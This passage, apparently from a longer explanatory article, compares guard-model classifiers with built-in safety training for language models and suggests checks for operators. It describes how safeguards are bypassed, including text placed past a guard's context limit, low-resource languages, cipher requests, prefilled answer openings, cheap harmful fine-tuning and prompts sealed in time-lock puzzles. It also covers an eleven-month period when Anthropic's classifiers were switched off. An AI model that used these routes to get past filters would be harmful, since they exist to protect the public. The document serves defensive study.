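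The paper doesn't explain the error, but errors are easy to make in streaming because the guarded model, the guard and the program that sends text to the user all run at once. If the program sends text in batches, or the guarded model generates text faster than the guard can check it, a stop signal can arrive after the program has sent the text.

Testing the classifier alone can't reveal this fault. To check for late stops, the researchers cut each answer where the software should have stopped it, so they assumed that the software would stop there. The bounty programme found the fault because participants were using the whole system. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the deployment software as well as the classifier.

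Some services choose to accept a delay like this. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an asynchronous mode, in which users receive text before the filter has checked it and the application has to remove anything the filter later flags. Microsoft recommends the default mode, which checks text first, for applications that can't remove text after showing it. Even if the application removes the text, a user may already have read or copied it.

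### Eleven months without a guard

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The company disclosed this in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

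According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a single flag meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, the software didn't record what the classifiers would have caught, and nobody could review it.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors' checks were too weak to keep out someone who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to get harmful answers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

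Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have been used for good or harm, but no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects building a weapon to take weeks of guidance.

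This is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, though it depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, the group in which Anthropic says an attacker could have hidden. Staff read only 30 of the red-teamers' 378 flagged transcripts (8%). They found nothing bad in those 30, but by the usual 95% standard, as many as 36 of the 378 could still be bad. A real attacker's questions would also look much like a red-teamer's, so even a careful reader might not be able to tell them apart.

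The gap also undermined an earlier safety assessment. Anthropic published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, and that report didn't consider the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It now believes that other undiscovered gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

A second incident on the contractor platforms supports that view. Also in April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifiers set to block. Anthropic ended this access the day it found out.

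Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sensibly concludes from the eleven-month gap that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programmes have spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, whereas the contractors needed no skill because no classifier was checking their traffic. Finding out which traffic the current classifier doesn't check may therefore do more good than spending money on a slightly better one.

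In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address one source of gaps in safeguards, but an operator with several products, vendors and test systems will have others.

### When the two models don't match

Even when every request goes through the guard, the guarded model may be able to read things that the guard can't.

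Some guards can read much less text than the chat models they protect. BERT, the basis of many small classifiers, reads at most 512 tokens, while many current chat models accept more than 100,000. If the software cuts the text to fit, an attacker can put the harmful part after the cut. If it rejects long texts, as Uber does with 2.1% of its traffic, it blocks harmless ones too. It can also split the text and check each piece, but then false alarms add up. A document of 20,000 tokens makes 40 pieces, and if each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the document has a 3.9% chance. To bring that back to 0.1%, the operator would have to set the threshold so high that only one harmless piece in 40,000 exceeds it, and the guard would then miss more harmful text. Splitting also misses a harmful request whose parts look harmless separately.

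**Language.** WildGuard let through 80% of harmful Bengali requests in Wang and colleagues' test, which shows how large this mismatch can be. Packt's *Unlocking Creativity with Azure OpenAI* lists eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested its filters, but the models behind them can answer in many more. The filters also may not work equally well in all eight. A user complained in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that the filter blocked harmless phrases significantly more often in French, one of the eight, than in English. That is one person's experience, but any operator can check it by sending the same harmless requests in both languages.

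**File types.** A guard that reads only text can't judge a photograph or scanned page that the guarded model can read. Sometimes the guard could read the file but never receives it, because the software checks chat messages and handles uploads separately. If the software also doesn't record that it skipped the check, unchecked uploads look the same in the log as files the guard found harmless.

**A new guarded model.** Replacing the guarded model can raise the attack success rate even if the guard performs as well as before, and operators often leave the guard alone because nothing seems wrong with it. Suppose the guard passes 40% of jailbreak attempts, and the old model answered 25% of those harmfully but the new one answers 60%. The attack success rate then rises from 10% to 24%, although the guard's own test results haven't changed. The new model may also generate text faster than a streaming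 guard can check it, or accept images when the old one didn't. If the guard is a linear probe, it would need retraining.

The new model can also be stricter than the old one, and users may then blame the guard. Mujtaba (2026) reported false positives on Microsoft's forum and was told that GPT-5.4 seemed somewhat more restrictive than GPT-5.1 or 5.2, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. To find the cause, the reply suggested creating a new filter at the loosest setting and trying again. If the refusals continue, they probably come from the guarded model.

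Test results apply only to the pair of models and the threshold tested, so changing the guard can also make old results useless. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report cites the results of a large public challenge but warns that the deployed classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and had to meet a lower false positive rate.

### Checks an operator can run

The most useful routine check is to send known harmful items through the service and see whether it blocks them. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August disclosures, recommends doing this regularly, because a guard that has stopped running looks the same as one that has found nothing harmful. The items should score far above the threshold, so that a miss indicates a fault rather than a borderline score. The set should also include a few harmless items, to detect a guard that has started to block everything.

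The operator has to send these items through every route text can take to the guarded model: the app, the API, file uploads, vendors' platforms, internal tools and each supported language, because results from one route are weak evidence about the others. Chooi (2023), in *Why content filtering for chinese not working for OpenAI chat api*, reported that Microsoft's filter caught a harmful Chinese message on the company's test page but missed it when it was sent through the API, with settings that Chooi said were the same.

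Test items must also take the same path as real requests. A flag for internal use disabled Anthropic's classifiers, so it is risky to mark test items as internal to prevent account bans or distorted statistics. The operator can instead send them from ordinary accounts and remove that traffic from the statistics afterwards.

For streaming answers, the test should record the last token that reached the user's device and compare it with the token at which the guard flagged the answer. Any gap larger than the design allows is a fault like the one in the bounty programme.

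A second check compares the number of answers that leave the service with the number of verdicts. Each answer should have a verdict, or a recorded error, under the same reference number. The software that records the answers must not depend on the switch that turns blocking on and off. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, this comparison would have shown about 12 million exchanges a month and no verdicts.

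Alerts on the flag rate can reveal partial failures, such as one server running an old version. If a route normally has 200 flags a day, chance alone will rarely push the number below about 160, so a day with 120 is worth investigating. If a route normally has two flags a day, it will have none on 13% of days by chance, and the operator would need to see about three days in a row without flags before suspecting a failure. Routes with few flags therefore need test items to detect these failures.

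An alert that fires only when the flag rate drops would have missed Anthropic's gap, because the classifiers had never run on that traffic and the rate had always been zero. Each route also needs an expected minimum rate. The contractor platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day. The newest Constitutional Classifiers would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or about 200 exchanges a day at that volume. Red-teamers should have triggered even more flags, so a count of zero on the first day would have been a clear warning.

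A monitor that reads only a small random sample of exchanges can miss repeated misuse entirely. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors for internal use reads only 0.2% of some traffic. If someone misuses a model in 100 exchanges, a random 0.2% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

Before changing the guard, the policy, the threshold or the guarded model, the operator should run a regression test, which compares the new combination with the old one on the same items. Totals can hide new misses. If the old guard catches 900 of 1,000 harmful items and the new one catches 905, the new one may catch 40 that the old one missed but miss 35 that the old one caught, and those 35 could all be in one language. Someone should read the newly missed items before the update goes out. The test also needs harmless requests from real traffic, long conversations and every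 file type the guarded model accepts.

The operator can also use the same test to check what happens when the guard fails. On a copy of the service, the operator can shut the guard down, slow it until it exceeds its time limit, and make it return an unreadable verdict, then check whether the service blocks the requests, whether it logs the failure, and how long an alert takes to reach someone. The operator also needs the previous guard ready to restore, with its threshold and policy, in case the update still goes wrong.

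## Deciding between a guard model and built-in safety

If a guard model skips some traffic or can't classify Bengali text, harm results only when the guarded model gives a harmful answer. Better built-in safety would therefore make many of the failures described so far less serious, and a model that always refused harmful requests would need no guard. Developers can train a model towards that goal in several ways.

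### Refusal training

The most common way to build safety into a model is to train it when to refuse. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generates many answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can depend too much on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI study, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the refusal-trained model o3 for the same details about igniting fireworks material from a distance in two wordings. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was blunter. Yuan and colleagues also warn that pushing refusal training too hard makes a model refuse harmless requests.

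Safety training may also mainly change the first few tokens a model writes, according to research summarised in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports a result consistent with this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests, but with 84.9% when the attacker supplied the opening words of the answer. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can supply those words.

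Developers can add known attacks to the training data, but this may make the model worse at other tasks. Zou and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral's 7B model. On average, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time against the ordinary version and 31.7% of the time against the version trained to resist them. However, the training lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 7.60 to 6.00 out of 10.

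### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many failures to two features of earlier training: the model has to answer at once, and it has to infer the rules from labelled examples without seeing them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy and trains it to reason about that text before it answers.

OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each training prompt, it put the relevant part of its safety policy in the system message and had the model reason and answer. It then deleted the policy from these examples and fine-tuned the model on them, so the model learned to recall the rules. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a scoring model that was given the policy.

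In OpenAI's example, a user sends the model o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells it not to print the decoded text. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, finds that the user wants help hiding from the police, and refuses. A guard model that couldn't decode the cipher would have only scrambled letters to classify.

OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing jailbreaks without refusing harmless prompts. Some of that gain may come from reasoning in general. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models usually follow written rules better than models that answer directly. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare ordinary ability before and after the training. The obvious drawback is the time spent reasoning, though a reasoning model would spend much of that time anyway.

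Small models can learn deliberative alignment from large ones. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes fine-tuning a weaker model on reasoning and answers written by a stronger teacher model. Larger teachers generally produced safer examples.

### Circuit breaking

A model trained to refuse can still write the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Circuit breaking tries to disrupt that ability by changing the activations that occur while the model writes harmful text.

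Zou and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained adapters, like those in LoRA-Guard, on a second copy. The training data had one set of harmful texts and one of harmless texts, and the loss had a part for each:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of old and new activations), on harmful text

retain loss = distance between old and new activations, on harmless text

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore pushes the activations for harmful text towards something unrelated to the original, so the model breaks off or writes nonsense, and keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

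α × (1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t/2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both parts.

Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests, so its activations on such requests are those of a model about to refuse. To avoid capturing these, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful set and kept only the harmful answers.

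The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Attack | Before | After circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Search algorithm, unreadable text | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prompts refined by a language model | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Requests in other languages | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Attacker supplies the opening words | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attacker alters the model's activations | 91.2 | 8.7 |
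| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The model's general ability hardly changed. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3. The finished model needs no more computation than before.

These are impressive results for a method that adds nothing to running costs. But none of the ten tests used multi-turn attacks, which defeated nearly every guard that Wang and colleagues tested. The method's settings were also chosen using attacks from the same benchmark as the final test, though from a separate part of it.

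### Helping only as far as is safe

A question about viruses or computer security may have a harmless general answer and a dangerous detailed one. A model that can only comply or refuse handles such questions badly. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which are answers that help as much as its safety policy allows.

The method builds on deliberative alignment. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and declining with a reason and a safer suggestion. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns

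reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A complete set of instructions for a crime might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. If a general overview with some useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1, its reward is 0.6, so training favours the overview.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the safety method, safe completions or refusal training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version with safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. It scored slightly higher for helpfulness on harmless requests, and more than a point higher on a four-point scale on openly harmful ones, where it explained itself or offered alternatives instead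 of only refusing. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's mistakes also tended to be less serious than o3's. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made biology answers more helpful but not measurably safer, and slightly more answers to openly malicious requests about crime were unsafe. Since the prompts came from ordinary traffic, the study doesn't show how well the method works against determined attackers.

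*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### Why leading developers still use classifiers

Built-in safety has improved quickly. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks that sought forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI says the model also refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still added classifiers and systems that look for misuse afterwards, because it judged the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. One successful jailbreak of such a model could do serious damage.

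Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights and so the same built-in safety. It kept Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's classifiers, from the public because the model could significantly help well-resourced groups with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic measured that danger mostly on an early version without safety training, so the tests measure what an attacker would gain by defeating the training, but not how often attackers would succeed in defeating it.

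The classifiers also limit what the public version can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives results on the Agents' Last Exam test. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%. If that is a weighted average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap between the two models' pass rates doesn't exactly measure the loss from diverting them.

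### What each approach does better

The strongest practical argument for a guard model is that its owner can change it without changing the model it guards. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of the launch. Retraining Fable 5 itself would have meant testing all its other abilities again. Developers can also make a quick fix by changing the system message. Anthropic did this when Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and left the lasting fix to the training of future models.

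A guard also leaves the model's answers unchanged unless it intervenes. A business that uses a model through an API can add a guard, but it can't apply circuit breaking or any other method that changes the weights.

Built-in safety needs no second model in memory. It can also use all the information available to the main model, including earlier messages, uploaded files and the model's own reasoning, while a guard model can use only what the software sends it. Built-in safety also has no separate component that someone could switch off by accident, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

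Built-in safety also stays with the weights when someone copies them. Anthropic concedes that a highly capable state attacker might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The thief could then run the model without its classifiers, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

But fine-tuning can remove built-in safety too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training, though less. Circuit breaking may be harder to undo, but Zou and colleagues' ten tests didn't include fine-tuning. Neither a guard model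 nor built-in safety is a serious obstacle for someone with the weights and a little skill. For a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer records, accidental weakening matters more than deliberate removal.

### Whether the two add up

Wang and colleagues ran their nine attacks on a second guarded model, Vicuna-13B, which has much weaker built-in safety than Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over the nine attacks, in per cent.

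| Guard | Llama-3: pass rate | Llama-3: attack success | Vicuna: pass rate | Vicuna: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7 | – | 62.3 |
| Llama Guard | 70.4 | 22.7 | 80.2 | 50.6 |
| WildGuard | 35.2 | 14.3 | 35.2 | 18.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 15.6 |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| GradientCuff | 26.9 | 14.8 | 57.2 | 41.1 |

(Wang and colleagues print 64.9% for Vicuna without a guard, but their nine individual rates average 62.3%.)

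GuardReasoner stopped three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Vicuna and 43% of those against Llama-3. Vicuna with GuardReasoner was safer than Llama-3 without a guard, and almost as safe as Llama-3 with GuardReasoner. The pattern is clearer without X-Teaming, an attack that succeeded at least 90% of the time against either model with GuardReasoner or WildGuard. The average attack success rate is then 58% for Vicuna alone, 15% for Llama-3 alone, 6% for Vicuna with GuardReasoner and 4% for Llama-3 with GuardReasoner.

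A guard model and built-in safety protect better together than either does alone, but a good guard makes much less difference when the model's built-in safety is also good. The gap between 6% and 4% is small enough that chance may explain much of it.

GradientCuff is the exception. It was competitive on Llama-3 but let 41% of attacks succeed on Vicuna, because it relies on the guarded model's own tendency to refuse and works poorly when that tendency is weak. An operator with a poorly protected model needs a guard that detects attacks independently of that model.

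The Vicuna results also confirm the earlier concern about WildGuard in Bengali. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 25.4% of the Bengali requests without a guard and to 18.7% with WildGuard.

### When the guard and the model miss the same attacks

If the guard and the model failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would give the attack success rate of the pair. In reality, the calculation is

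attack success rate = share of attempts the model answers harmfully × share of those attempts that the guard passes

The last term covers only the attempts that beat the model, and it can be quite different from the guard's ordinary pass rate.

The 1,000 jailbreaks collected online are a good test because both guarded models received the same prompts. Llama Guard passed 56% of them. Without a guard, 78 of the prompts succeeded against Llama-3. If Llama Guard and Llama-3 failed independently, about 44 would have succeeded with the guard added, but 62 did, so the guard passed about 79% of the prompts that worked on Llama-3 alone. Against Vicuna, 474 prompts succeeded without a guard and 194 with one, so Llama Guard passed only 41% of the prompts that worked on Vicuna alone.

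The most likely explanation is that many of the jailbreaks that work on Vicuna are crude and easy for a guard to detect, while the few that work on Llama-3 are better disguised and also get past the guard. An operator who multiplies two published failure rates will then overestimate how much protection the combination gives, particularly if the guarded model is a strong one.

Overlap also explains why a guard that lets fewer attempts through can still leave more successful attacks. On Llama-3, GradientCuff had a lower pass rate than GuardReasoner (26.9% against 28.0%) but a higher attack success rate (14.8% against 13.5%). GradientCuff stopped 85% of the Bengali requests, but this prevented few successful attacks because Llama-3 alone answered only 4.4% of those requests harmfully. It let through 48% of the mutated templates, which succeeded against unguarded Llama-3 half the time, while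 GuardReasoner let through 2%.

On Llama-3, the version of GuardReasoner that checks answers had the lowest pass rate in the comparison, 14.1%, but the version that checks requests had a slightly lower attack success rate. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that the answer-checking version caught much that Llama-3 was already refusing. The discrepancy also arises partly because the two pass rates aren't comparable. The request-checking version's 28.0% includes many attempts that Llama-3 went on to refuse, while the answer-checking version's 14.1% includes none. Operators should compare guards by the attack success rate with their own guarded model.

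### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball and colleagues prove that there can be models no fast outside filter can protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, sealed messages that take little work to create but a set amount of computation to open. To open the best-known kind, the reader has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring a number *t* times in a row and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The number *n* is the product of two large primes, *p* and *q*. The sender knows them, so the sender can first replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and finish in far fewer steps. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a reader who has only *n*.

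In the proof, an attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks ordinary. The guarded model has enough computation to solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that has to run much faster than the model can't solve it, and Ball and colleagues show that the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. More training data wouldn't help, because the filter would still have too little computation.

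The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter uses much less computation than the model, has no access to the model's weights or activations while in use, and lets nearly all harmless prompts through. Harmless prompts must also vary enough for an attacker to hide something in them.

More importantly, the model in the proof is artificial and was designed to look for these puzzles, solve them and obey what they contain. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that any real chatbot is like that. It also doesn't limit how many ordinary jailbreaks a guard can catch, so it is compatible with the test in which Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate from 14% to 95%.

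A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. The guarded model can often decode text that a smaller guard can't, as o1 did with the cipher, and the gap may grow as guarded models improve. A linear probe partly avoids this problem, and falls outside the theorem, because it uses the guarded model's activations after that model has begun to process the text.

Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter that reads answers can fail even when it has more computation than the model. But the proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle, which takes far more computation than either the model or the filter has. The closest real case would be an answer whose consequences nobody can foresee by reading it. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain customers.

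They conclude that judgement has to be part of the model itself. The theorems only partly support this, because they show that outside filters can't guarantee safety for every model but don't show that training can.

### An assistant on a phone

A developer who wants to put a small assistant on phones should start with built-in safety, because it uses no extra memory, battery or time. The developer can choose a model that already refuses well, apply circuit breaking, and fine-tune it on policy reasoning written by a larger model. A model that fits on a phone is also less able to help with the most serious crimes, so occasional failures are easier to accept.

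Most such apps would be better off without a guard model. The pruned Llama Guard would fit in memory but could keep users waiting. The fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier is probably faster, but with its false positive rate of about 3%, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would get a false alarm about every other day. An owner who wants harmful answers can also install a different model with no protection.

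A guard model might make sense in an app for children, because parents may accept more false alarms and few of the users would know how to remove it. The developer should raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough that the app is pleasant to use, then check that the guard still catches enough harmful content to be worth keeping.

### A company serving an open-weight model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls all the software around it, so its customers can't remove the guard model. The company also has the weights, so it can improve the built-in safety. The easiest way to do that is to choose a better-protected model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing Vicuna with Llama-3 lowered the average attack success rate from 62% to 24% without a guard model.

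Whether a guard is then worth adding depends on how often the chosen model still gives harmful answers. The company can estimate the price of each harmful answer prevented:

harmless exchanges blocked per harmful answer prevented = false alarms / (harmful requests × share the model answers harmfully × guard's recall on those)

In the earlier example, a guard with 90% recall checks a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and flags about 500 harmless ones. If the model on its own would answer a quarter of the harmful requests, the guard prevents 22.5 harmful answers and blocks about 22 harmless exchanges for each one prevented. If the model would answer only 2%, the guard prevents 1.8 harmful answers and blocks about 280 harmless exchanges for each. The second ratio is probably worse in practice, because the attacks that beat a strong model are often the ones a guard misses.

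A general-purpose chatbot built on a model like Vicuna clearly needs a guard. A company that uses a well-protected model to answer questions about parcel deliveries may reasonably decide that a few rude or embarrassing answers do less harm than blocking hundreds of customers. If it wants a guard, it should choose a separate one that checks the answer together with the request, because this reduces false alarms.

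The company has to repeat the measurement each time it fine-tunes the model, even on harmless data. A model that answered 2% of harmful requests when it was downloaded may answer many more after a month of training on support tickets, in which case it needs a guard that wasn't worth having before.

### A developer of a frontier model

A single successful attack on a leading model can do great harm, so it makes sense for its developer to use both kinds of protection, for different harms. Training suits the many everyday harms where the right answer depends on context and a slightly wrong one is rarely a disaster. In conversations about self-harm, for example, a blunt refusal can itself do damage. Classifiers suit narrow subjects with catastrophic consequences, such as biological weapons, where the developer can specify what to block and accept some false alarms.

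The developer also has options that other operators lack. It can read the model's activations, so it can run a probe on all traffic with little extra compute, and use self-assessment to find misuse afterwards. It can also vary the built-in safety by account. For example, OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts that seem risky.

As the model becomes more capable, the developer has to reconsider how cautious the classifiers should be. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. It had also made the classifiers more precise, so they still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

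Releasing a model's weights would remove most of its protections, because the classifiers, probes and account checks would stay on the developer's servers and other people could fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If a model is safe to offer only with a guard around it, its developer shouldn't publish the weights.
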